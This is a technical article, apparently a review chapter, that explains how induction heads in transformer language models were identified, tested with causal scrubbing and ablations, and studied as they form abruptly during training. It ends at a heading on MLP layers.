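The faulty measure happened to be well suited to finding induction heads. It responded to how much a second-layer head builds its queries from the subspace that a first-layer head writes to. An induction head relies on this overlap to match the current token with a copied one, so the bug highlighted the induction circuit and filtered out other composition. The original diagram seemed to show significant composition with only one first-layer head. The corrected diagram still shows that link but also shows others, most notably between two of the induction heads and a head that attends to the last several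 tokens.

The correction also slightly weakens the researchers' answer to the charge that their test was circular. They had selected the heads with a measure already tuned to the kind of matching the eigenvalue test was supposed to confirm. But that measure was a norm, which has no sign, so selecting heads with it could not have guaranteed positive eigenvalues.

More importantly, the simple circuit, in which one previous-token head feeds several induction heads, was incomplete even for the model it was based on. Elhage and colleagues had already written that other two-layer models develop heads that attend further back, presumably so induction heads can match more than one token. After the correction, their main example seemed to be one of those models.

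### Redwood Research's replication

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described an independent replication in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's two-layer attention-only models reliably developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. The induction head matched the current token mainly through K-composition. The previous-token head copied information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix translated it back into the usual token embedding.

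The Redwood researchers then tested how well the simple description accounts for the heads' attention. They replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect description of a head's attention pattern would recover 100% of the head's benefit. For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attends exactly one token back recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Letting the pattern also respond to longer matches, of the form [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's benefit remained unexplained, even though the experiment left its OV circuit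 unchanged.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research later tested the whole circuit with a stricter method, *Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation of a model implies which activations should not matter. If the explanation is correct, researchers should be able to replace those activations with ones from an unrelated text without changing the model's performance. Any loss of performance shows that the explanation is incomplete. Unlike zeroing a head, this replacement gives later parts of the model the kind of inputs they normally receive.

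In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood researchers applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They identified one previous-token head and two induction heads from the attention patterns. They ran the tests on ordinary web text, at tokens where counting earlier continuations tends to improve on bigram statistics. This choice favoured the theory, and they noted that recovery was lower when they included all tokens.

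The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers then asked how much of this 0.053 difference a given explanation could restore. In the simple explanation, the induction heads' queries come only from the embedding of the current token, their keys only from the previous-token head acting on the preceding token, and their values only from the embedding of the source token.

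Enforcing the claim about values alone restored 90% of the difference, compared with 79% for keys and only 51% for queries. Enforcing all three together restored 35%, a loss of about 0.194. The errors seem to compound, since multiplying the three separate figures gives 36%. The people who had proposed the theory were not greatly surprised. Some of Olsson's co-authors guessed the figures roughly correctly after hearing about the experiment.

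The researchers then extended the explanation in steps.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effects of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treats three first-layer heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
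| Allows for exceptions in the previous-token head's attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The largest gain came from restoring one of the routes by which the induction heads receive the current token's identity, a change that hardly affects the algorithm. Many first-layer heads attend substantially to the current position, which adds a transformed copy of the current token to the stream. The induction heads had learned to read this copy as well as the original embedding, but the simple explanation had cut it off.

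The step to three tokens changes the algorithm. Suppose a text contains "X A B" and "Y A C" and then reaches "X A". A head that matches only A will split its attention between B and C. If the head adds 3 to the attention score when the token before A also matches, B gets about 20 times as much attention as C. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads use the tokens before the match to attend to the continuation more likely to be right.

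The gain from 76% to 86% came from accounting for three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. All the copies have the same embedding, so the result is almost the same as attending only to the current position. The earlier tests had replaced these heads' attention patterns with patterns from other texts, where the copies are in different places, and this destroyed information that the induction heads used. The last step deals with irregularities in the previous-token head. At the "ve" of "I've", for example, the head partly skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". When the researchers left the previous-token head and the other three heads entirely unrestricted, they recovered 91%, but that explanation makes fewer claims about what the heads do.

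In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues repeated this test at Redwood with a similar model and a stricter metric. The earlier study compared average losses, so overestimating the loss on one token could cancel out underestimating it on another. Goldowsky-Dill's team instead averaged the absolute error over every token in their text sample. By this measure, the simple explanation accounted for 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding information that other first-layer heads carry from the relevant positions raised this to 48.6%, and a three-token window raised it to 55.2%.

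They then looked at individual predictions to see what was still missing. They found that one induction head also pays some attention to earlier tokens that tend to recur, whether or not the token before them matches the current token. They called this parroting, and it works much like a one-layer copying head. Including it raised the share explained to 73.5%. Ordinary induction can also cause errors. One article in their text mentions the "Newport Folk" festival and then the "Newport Jazz" festival, and at the second "Newport" the model predicts "Folk". The model did better on "Jazz" when the induction circuit was impaired.

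The figures of 65%, 35% and 28% are compatible because the tests differed. Scherlis's test replaced only the induction head's attention scores, while the later tests also restricted the information that reached the head, and each study used its own sample of tokens and measure of error. Together the figures suggest that the simple circuit identifies the right heads and their main operation but poorly explains how an induction head's target is selected in ordinary text. A head that used only a single-token match, through a single route, would provide well under half the benefit of a real one. The 2021 analysis could not have shown this, because a head would not be expected to parrot on random tokens. Its positive eigenvalues also indicate only that a matching term exists, not how much of the head's behaviour that term explains.

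### The pointer-arithmetic variant in GPT-2

The same behaviour can also arise without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they called pointer arithmetic. It relies on GPT-2 adding a position embedding to the residual stream, where heads can copy it. The toy models supply position information only when they compute queries and keys.

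In "A B C A", an earlier head at position 4 attends to the previous copy of the current token, at position 1. It copies the positional embedding from position 1 into the residual stream at position 4, recording where the token last appeared. The induction head builds its query from this embedding and shifts it forward by one, so that the query matches the key at position 2. The head then attends to B and copies it as before.

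A linear map can perform the shift if positions are encoded as points on circles, with each step along the text moving the point by a fixed angle. Writing position $p$ as $(\cos \omega p, \sin \omega p)$, the map is a rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega & -\sin\omega \\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega p \\ \sin \omega p \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega (p+1) \\ \sin \omega (p+1) \end{pmatrix}$$

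The earlier head now changes the query at the current position, not the key at B, so this is Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) contrasts the two versions. The induction head compares token identities in the K-composition version and positions in the Q-composition version. Both complete a repeated random sequence, so this behaviour alone cannot show which one a model uses. Removing heads could distinguish them, because the Q-composition version depends on a head that finds duplicate tokens and would still work if every previous-token head were removed.

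GPT-2 also appears to have the ordinary version. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines K-composition between a previous-token head in one GPT-2 layer and an induction head in the next. The pointer version needs position information in the residual stream, so not every model can use it. Rotary attention, a popular method, encodes position by rotating queries and keys and adds no position information to the stream. Pythia and OLMo use rotary attention, so their induction heads have to find their targets some other way.

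## The abrupt formation of induction heads during training

GPT-2's pointer-arithmetic heads complete repeated text just as other induction heads do, but a test that looks for a previous-token head's output in their keys would miss them. In 2021, the Anthropic researchers used the name "induction heads" for heads with a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, so they did not need to decide whether behaviour or mechanism defined the term. For the 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues needed a stricter definition because they wanted to find such heads in models with up to 40 layers and follow them through training.

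### Defining induction heads by what they do

The 2021 eigenvalue test did not carry over to large models, because their MLP layers apply nonlinear functions between the tokens and a later head's attention scores.

Olsson's team defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens, which the researchers had already used in 2021, rule out heads that rely on ordinary word statistics.

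To score prefix matching, the researchers generated 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated them four times after a start-of-sequence token. The score is the average share of a head's attention that goes where induction would send it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for the simpler case of $n$ random tokens that appear twice:

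$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. In "A B C A B C", $n$ is 3, and the score averages the attention from position 4 to position 2, from 5 to 3, and from 6 to 4. A perfect induction head scores 1. Aoyama's team used $n = 50$, at which a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

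For the copying score, Olsson's team converted a head's output directly into logits and kept only the increases above the average. They then measured how much of the total increase went to the attended token and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. The score captures only the head's direct effect on the prediction, so it misses anything later layers do with the output. The team also forgot to include the start-of-sequence token in this test, so some heads that matched prefixes in real text got unusually low scores.

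In the small attention-only models, where both approaches work, the new scores correlated well with the old measurements from the weights. Outsiders can also apply the new definition easily. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, used it on public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, he reported that candidate induction heads appeared mostly from the middle layers onwards. In Anthropic's models, they appeared in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer ones.

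The definition's main limitation is that it does not specify a mechanism, so a head can pass by using a previous-token head, pointer arithmetic or something nobody has described. Passing is also weak evidence of what the head does the rest of the time, since random tokens would not reveal the parroting that Redwood Research later found in ordinary text.

No clear cutoff separates induction heads from other heads. The scores form a continuum with a distinct high-scoring group, and the separation is less sharp in large models. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the attended token. These are not induction heads, but they would look like them in the study's charts of heads forming during training, which show prefix matching and not copying.

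### Thirty-four models over the course of training

The study covered 34 models, each trained once. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half attention-only and half with MLPs. The researchers trained these on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each. Six larger models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 snapshots each. The rest were small models trained only on internet books, and a few used to test a change to the attention keys.

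In all models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference started below 0.15 nats, rose abruptly to about 0.4 early in training and then stayed roughly constant. In the large models, the rise came perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training. Olsson and colleagues had expected a more gradual rise, since most abilities improve steadily with training and with model size.

To check that the jump was not specific to the 50th and 500th tokens, the researchers also plotted how quickly loss falls with the logarithm of a token's position. Before the jump, loss largely stopped falling at around the 50th token, but after the jump it kept falling well beyond that point.

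In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of a few heads rose steeply, while most heads stayed near zero throughout. The average loss over all tokens also showed a small bump, where it fell faster than just before or after. Loss curves normally flatten out steadily, and this was the only place where these did not. Whatever changed here must have affected a large number of predictions, because a narrower improvement, such as learning arithmetic, would be invisible in an average over so many tokens.

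The researchers then looked at which predictions changed. They took one token from each of 10,000 passages and recorded every snapshot's loss on each token, making each snapshot a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these points varied most, and plotted each model's path through training along them. The paths turned sharply in the same window, meaning that the models began to improve on a different mix of tokens.

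In the Harry Potter passage, the final "leys" in "Dursleys" became much easier for the model to predict when the word had appeared earlier. "Potter" became harder to predict in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then and the model now predicted "D". An induction head would cause both changes. Olsson and colleagues presented the passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

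One-layer models formed no induction heads, their token-loss difference never rose much, and their loss curves had no bump. Among the small models, the deeper models' loss curves first diverged from the one-layer curve at the bump, so a second layer had brought little visible benefit before then.

Olsson and colleagues called this transition the phase change, comparing it to ice melting. They place it between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their main discussion, but between about 1 and 3 billion in their technical description of the small models. This inconsistency matters for ruling out other causes.

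### From co-occurrence to cause

Two sharp transitions happened together in dozens of models, so they are almost certainly connected, and the simplest explanation is that induction heads produce the improvement. Over 75% of the final token-loss difference appears during the phase change. (A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 would account for only 62.5%, so the higher figure implies a starting value below 0.1.) Olsson and colleagues noted that one might naively credit induction heads with that share, but stressed that they had shown only that the heads and the improvement appear together.

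The order of the training data is a possible confound. Models trained on the same dataset received the same text in the same order, so an unusually repetitive stretch of documents could have triggered the change in all of them at once. This is unlikely, because the models trained only on books went through the same change on different text.

The training schedule is harder to rule out as an influence. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the phase change did not appear to match any scheduled change in the training settings. For the small models, the learning rate increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, dropped at about 5 billion. Neither change falls inside a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. But if the phase change took place between 1 and 3 billion, the learning rate was still rising when it began, as their technical description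 acknowledges. One-layer models on the same schedule showed no phase change, so the schedule alone cannot have caused it, though it could still have influenced the timing.

The researchers had too few snapshots of the large models to show that the changes coincided. They saved these models each time the number of training steps doubled. One snapshot came at 2.15 billion tokens. With a constant number of tokens per step, the next two would come at 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one would fall between 2.5 and 5 billion. The two largest models processed more tokens per step after 2.15 billion, so their next snapshot came even later. If the heads had formed a billion tokens before the token-loss difference rose, the gap might not have appeared in the large-model data. The evidence for close timing comes mainly from the small models, which had about 50 snapshots in the same range.

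A shared cause is also possible. The phase change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would allow both induction heads and other combinations that help with later tokens. The comparison with one-layer models cannot separate these explanations, because one-layer models cannot combine heads at all. The problem is worse in large models because they have many more heads, and so more room for other combinations. Olsson and colleagues considered a shared cause the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis for large models.

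Although the final score is nearly constant, a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats at the end of training need not come from the same mechanism as the same difference just after the phase change. The model's loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so to keep the same gap it must make harder predictions at the 500th, perhaps using new mechanisms. Small and large models with similar scores may also rely on different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues thought their case was stronger for the phase change than for a fully trained model. Few-shot learning is a separate matter, and Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that a different set of heads performs it.

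Olsson's team could not settle these questions by observation alone, so they also changed the architecture and removed heads from trained models. Other researchers asked why induction heads form so suddenly, and most of them used much simpler training tasks.

### Three parts that need one another

Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so it is not obvious why a new ability should appear suddenly. A common explanation is that an induction head is useless without a previous-token head, which in turn is of little use without an induction head, so neither reduces the loss until both are partly in place.

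Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested a version of this idea. They trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where A and B stand for images of handwritten characters. The model must give the label that went with the matching image, here 0. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the model could not memorise them. With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models first reached a plateau at about 50%, where they gave equal weight to the two labels in the sequence and ignored the rest. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

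Singh's team first illustrated the plateau with a toy problem in which a model must learn several quantities that only matter when multiplied together. With single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ in place of their vectors, and a target product of 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

and gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

Each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ hardly changes while the other two are small. If all three start at 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.492 in the first 5 units of time, then to about 0.17 in the next 4. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1, $a$ changes at the rate $1 - a$, and the loss falls smoothly from the start. A plateau followed by a drop can therefore result from several components that would each learn smoothly if the others were already in place.

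To find these components in a real network, the researchers used a method they called clamping, in which they forced part of the circuit to produce its correct activations from the first training step and let the network learn the rest. They focused on one induction head and compared the resulting loss curves.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
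| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Matching and the previous-token step | Copying | Smooth decline |
| Copying | Matching and the previous-token step | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Copying and the previous-token step | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

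Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. Clamping the copying step shortens the plateau considerably, even though the model learns copying smoothly when everything else is in place. Researchers had mostly focused on the first two parts and assumed that copying was easy.

The three parts also respond differently to the data. Increasing the number of image classes delayed the phase change by slowing matching, but did not affect copying. Increasing the number of labels slowed copying and did not affect matching. Singh's team suggested that a larger vocabulary might similarly delay induction heads in language models, but did not test this.

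The researchers also found that the network formed more induction heads than it needed. Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task when they switched off the other seven throughout training, but learning took longer. The extra heads apparently speed up training.

Clamping provides stronger evidence than watching heads form, because it changes one part of the circuit and shows how the others respond. However, the model can reach a low loss on this task only through in-context learning. The experiment explains why induction appears suddenly when it is the only thing left to learn, but it cannot rule out that a language model learns other useful combinations of heads at the same time.

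### The cheaper strategy that comes first

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) studied a similar task with artificial vectors in place of images. The network had two single-head attention layers, followed by a small MLP that chose the label. Each sequence typically contained 8 item-label pairs, and there were 32 possible labels. This network also began by picking at random from the labels in the sequence, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. It then switched abruptly to the right answer as an induction head formed.

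Reddy reduced the induction head to a few adjustable numbers. Let $\beta$ set how strongly each label attends to the item before it, and let $\alpha$ set how strongly the final item attends to labels whose stored item matches it. With $N$ pairs in the sequence, the two attention layers give approximately

$$a = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N}, \qquad p = \frac{e^{\alpha a}}{e^{\alpha a} + 2N}$$

where $a$ is a label's attention to its own item and $p$ is the final item's attention to the correct label. A third number, $\xi$, sets how strongly the classifier turns that attention into an answer, so that the correct label's logit exceeds those of labels absent from the sequence by $\xi p$.

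The softmaxes are nested, so the effect of each parameter depends heavily on the others. With $N = 8$ and $\alpha = 8$, the final item places 13% of its attention on the correct label when $\beta$ is 0 and 99% when $\beta$ is 5. An improvement in the first layer that would have had almost no effect earlier in training can therefore suddenly have a large one. Reddy described the result as a cliff in the loss landscape, and gradient descent on this small model reproduced both the slow start and the sudden drop in loss.

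The slow start also helps the network reach the cliff. At first $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, and attention gives equal weight to everything in the sequence. Increasing $\xi$ still lowers the classifier's loss, because any label in the sequence is a better guess than one outside it. As $\xi$ grows, the gradients that train the attention layers grow too.

Reddy tested this by reducing the number of possible labels to 8 and including all of them in every sequence, so that guessing from the context was no better than guessing at random. Only two of six training runs then learned the in-context solution. The other four slowly converged to a worse one.

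Large language models may not need this preliminary stage. Many use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, and Reddy noted that this might align the output with the labels from the start.

Edelman and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Aoyama and colleagues, found a comparable sequence of stages on a task closer to language. They trained models on strings of two to eight symbols in which each symbol's probability depends on the one before it, and kept changing those probabilities so that the models could not memorise them. The models first treated all symbols as equally likely, then predicted each according to how often it had appeared in the string, and finally according to how often it had followed the current symbol. After the string "A B A C A B A", the second strategy favours A, which makes up four of the seven symbols. The third favours B, because the current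 symbol is A, which B has followed twice and C once.

The heads that Edelman and colleagues found attend to all the earlier continuations of the current symbol, which is the best strategy for this task. A head that divides its attention between two earlier continuations, B and C, is therefore estimating probabilities, though dividing attention would be a mistake if only the latest continuation counted.

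So the model learns a simpler strategy before it learns induction on all three tasks. The small language models in Olsson and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since their loss stayed close to the one-layer model's until the phase change. Before then, they had presumably learned mostly what one layer can do, such as bigrams and skip-trigrams.

### Three parameters and the length of the context

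*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by researchers at ETH Zürich, analyzes the process mathematically. They used another task with item-label pairs and a two-layer attention-only transformer, simplified so that each layer places its output alongside its input rather than adding the two. If the input vectors have $D$ dimensions, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 when $D$ is 64. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, only 19 independent quantities can change during training, whatever the value of $D$.

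The proof relies on symmetry. If the training data are equally likely to point in any direction, rotating or reflecting all the item vectors together leaves their distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must stay unchanged too. The only square matrices that every rotation and reflection leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity, so a block of weights with thousands of entries can vary in just one number. A few blocks that deal with position can vary in two. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that each training step averages over the whole data distribution. Models trained in the ordinary way ended up with the same structure, apart from some noise.

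In the experiments, only three of the 19 quantities grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label of the matching item, and the third copies that label to the output. They correspond to Reddy's $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $\xi$, and closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues isolated. When the ETH researchers let only these three change, an induction head formed in almost the same way, but slightly faster.

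They then worked out how long each part takes to form when there are $N$ pairs in the context. Copying forms first, in time proportional to $N$. Before attention has learned anything, it returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up about $1/N$ of that average, which gives the output layer a weak signal to learn from.

Matching comes next and takes time proportional to $N^2$. Even an untrained first layer mixes a little of each item into the label that follows it, and matching can begin from that trace. The trace has a strength of about $1/N$, and the second layer's untrained attention weakens it by a similar factor, so the gradient is proportional to $1/N^2$. Once matching works, the gradient towards the previous-token step is strong, and this last step forms quickly. The steps thus form in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them, and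 the induction head can start to form before the previous-token head exists.

The total time is therefore quadratic in context length, so doubling a long context makes an induction head take about four times as long to form. This part of the proof relies on further assumptions, including that the input vectors are perpendicular and that the question always concerns the last pair. The exact exponent applies only in that setting, and language-model training behaves rather differently.

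### Predicting the moment in language-model training

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that would hold for ordinary text. They trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web pages, varying the number of passages in each update (the batch size, $B$) and the number of tokens in each passage (the context size, $C$). For each run they recorded when the best prefix-matching score began to climb. They also included Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before induction heads emerged followed

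$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying the number of updates by $BC$, the tokens in each update, gives the number of training tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With a batch size of 512, it gives about 780 updates but 410 million tokens. Larger batches therefore make induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens, so the window of a few billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' study is not fixed across transformer training runs.

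The formula does not reproduce that window either. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, with contexts of up to 8,192 tokens. If every passage was that long, the formula predicts that induction heads would emerge at around 0.4 billion tokens, well before the earlier of the two windows they reported. The gap could arise because Olsson's team used longer contexts than any that Aoyama's team trained on, or because their learning rate was still rising at that stage. Aoyama's team also recorded only the start of the climb, rather than the whole transition.

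If timing depends on batch and context size but not on model size, models trained with similar settings should all form induction heads at about the same point. The similar timing across the 34 models is therefore only weak evidence that the heads improve in-context learning. The relevant evidence is that the heads and the token-loss difference changed together within each model.

Longer contexts appear to have opposite effects in the ETH analysis and in Aoyama's experiments. In the ETH task, each additional pair is a distraction, because only one pair contains the answer. A longer passage of ordinary text also adds distractions, but it gives each update more tokens and more repeated phrases to learn from. Aoyama's team found that induction heads emerged after fewer updates as contexts grew, and did not form at all with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

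Short passages of ordinary text hinder induction because they contain too few repetitions, not because of their length. Lieberum had found that models learn induction easily on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens. Aoyama's team kept the length fixed and selected passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens. A higher share produced stronger induction heads but did not change when they emerged, and at a share of 30% none formed.

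Repetition also has to be reliable for induction heads to form. In another experiment, Aoyama's team generated text from real bigram statistics and controlled the probability that an earlier token came up again and the probability that the same token then followed it. Induction heads formed when the first probability was 10% and the second 90%, but not when the figures were reversed, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. With the figures reversed, a model that predicted the earlier continuation would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

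## Changing the architecture and removing heads

Induction heads formed just as the token-loss difference jumped, but that doesn't show that they caused it. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed how attention keys work so that a one-layer model could do induction, and removed heads one at a time from small trained models. Both results support a causal role for induction heads, but only in models with at most six layers.

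### Smeared keys

One-layer models never show the jump, as one would expect if induction heads produce it. That is weak evidence, because one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. Olsson's team therefore looked for the smallest change that would make induction possible in one layer. A standard transformer needs a second layer only because an induction head's keys must contain information about the preceding token. The researchers supplied this information directly by mixing each key with the key before it, a design they called smeared keys:

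$$\hat{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\, k^h_{j-1}$$

Here $k^h_j$ is the ordinary key of head $h$ at position $j$, and $\alpha^h$ is a single learned number for that head. The function $\sigma$ converts $\alpha^h$ into a proportion between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its ordinary key. Queries and values are unchanged.

With smeared keys, the attention score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

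$$q_i \cdot \hat{k}_j = \sigma\, (q_i \cdot k_j) + (1-\sigma)\,(q_i \cdot k_{j-1})$$

The second term compares the current token with the token before the source. A two-layer model makes the same comparison through K-composition, but only after a previous-token head has copied information about that earlier token to the source position.

Suppose the tokens A B C A appear in the middle of a text, after some other token X. Let a match between query and ordinary key score 10 and a mismatch 0. The scores from the final A are then:

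| Token | Token before it | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (current) | C | 10 | 5 | 1 |

At σ = 1, this is an ordinary head, which attends to copies of A. At σ = 0.5, it splits its attention about equally between B and the two As. At σ = 0.1, B receives 99.9% of the attention among these four positions, and since the value at that position still describes B, the head can copy it. Smeared keys make induction possible in one layer, but the head still has to learn a low σ, a query that matches the key, and an OV circuit that copies.

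If induction heads are the main source of the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the jump, and deeper ones might show it earlier. If the heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer model with smeared keys showed the jump, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys showed it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues write in their main text that the jump came earlier in "two-layer and larger" models, but in their technical description they say they present only one-layer and two-layer versions.

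Each pair of models had the same training, so neither the learning-rate schedule nor the order of the data can explain the difference between them. The comparison also weakens the idea that the jump requires a general ability to combine heads across layers, since a one-layer model has no such ability and still showed the jump. However, smeared keys also let a head learn rules other than induction. For example, a head could attend to whatever followed an earlier "Mr" whenever the current token is "said". Like induction, that rule depends on the token before the source, but it doesn't require repetition. The jump alone is not enough to separate the contribution of such rules from that of induction.

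The smeared-key experiment shows much less about large models. Olsson's team concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, meaning that a transformer needs nothing more elaborate to get it. A large model might still use other mechanisms, or come to rely on different ones later in training. Smeared keys also make less difference to a model that already has many layers to form previous-token heads in.

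Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) later applied a similar idea at much larger scale in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*. Each head mixes both its keys and its values with those of the previous token, using four learned numbers. The researchers proved that one layer with one such head can represent an idealised induction rule exactly. The standard construction they compared it with needs two layers and twice the width, and only approximates the rule. On random sequences in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before, a one-layer model with the new attention learned induction perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model. A standard one-layer model struggled to learn it.

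Xu and colleagues also trained models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters and reported better performance or faster convergence than with standard attention. The change didn't help small models memorise fixed three-token sequences. The large-model results suggest that making induction easier is useful, but they don't show how much of a standard large model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

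### Removing one head at a time

The smeared-key experiment changes what a model can learn. To find out which heads a trained model uses, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models, using snapshots from throughout training. They mainly used the pattern-preserving method, which sets one head's output to zero but keeps every other head's attention pattern fixed. Because those patterns are fixed, the method doesn't measure a previous-token head's main contribution, which is to direct an induction head's attention.

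In an attention-only model with fixed attention patterns, the logits are a sum of terms from the direct path and the heads, apart from a rescaling by layer normalisation. Removing a head subtracts every term that contains it. The direct path depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads.

From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads.

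The researchers also checked whether removing a head affected the same predictions as the phase change. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed between the start and end of the phase change, and scaled this list to a unit vector $v$. For each head, they made a second list, $d_h$, of the changes in loss caused by removing it, and calculated the dot product $v \cdot d_h$. A negative result means removing the head tends to reverse the phase change.

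Suppose, using invented numbers for just two tokens from the Harry Potter passage, that the phase change lowers the loss on "leys" by 3 nats and raises the loss on "Potter" by 1, so that $v$ is about $(-0.95, 0.32)$. If removing a head raises the first loss by 2 and lowers the second by 0.5, the dot product of these changes with $v$ is about −2.1. Induction heads had negative scores like this one. This score is more specific than a fall in the token-loss difference because it also reflects which tokens became harder or easier to predict.

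### Why removing other heads raised the score

Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, so in-context learning appeared to improve even though the model was damaged. Olsson and colleagues explain that the model can predict some tokens either from ordinary word statistics or from earlier text. If removing a head impairs the model's use of word statistics, it can still predict some of those tokens from earlier text, which is more helpful at the 500th token than at the 50th.

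For example, suppose a model has a loss of 3.4 nats at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing a head raises these losses to 3.7 and 3.1, the difference grows to 0.6 even though the model has become worse at both positions. The difference grows because the model now depends more on context, not because it uses context better.

This also makes it hard to divide the token-loss difference into shares for individual heads. If most other heads have negative effects, the positive effects of the induction heads can add up to more than the total difference.

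Removing heads one at a time can also hide the importance of heads that do the same job. Suppose two induction heads each raise the logit of B by 4 in a vocabulary of four otherwise equally likely tokens. With both heads, B has a probability of 99.9%. Removing one head reduces this to 94.8% and raises the loss by only 0.05 nats, but removing both reduces it to 25% and raises the loss by 1.39 nats. The two separate effects add up to less than a tenth of the joint effect. This matters in practice because Singh and colleagues found that a network can form more induction heads than it needs. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that overlapping heads, together with the rescaling by layer normalisation, could mask each head's importance.

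*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes necessity from sufficiency. Necessity is the share of performance that a model loses without certain components, and sufficiency is the share it keeps when researchers disable everything else. The 2022 ablations measure the necessity of single heads, but they do not test whether the induction heads and the previous-token heads they rely on would together be sufficient.

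### The complication of MLP layers

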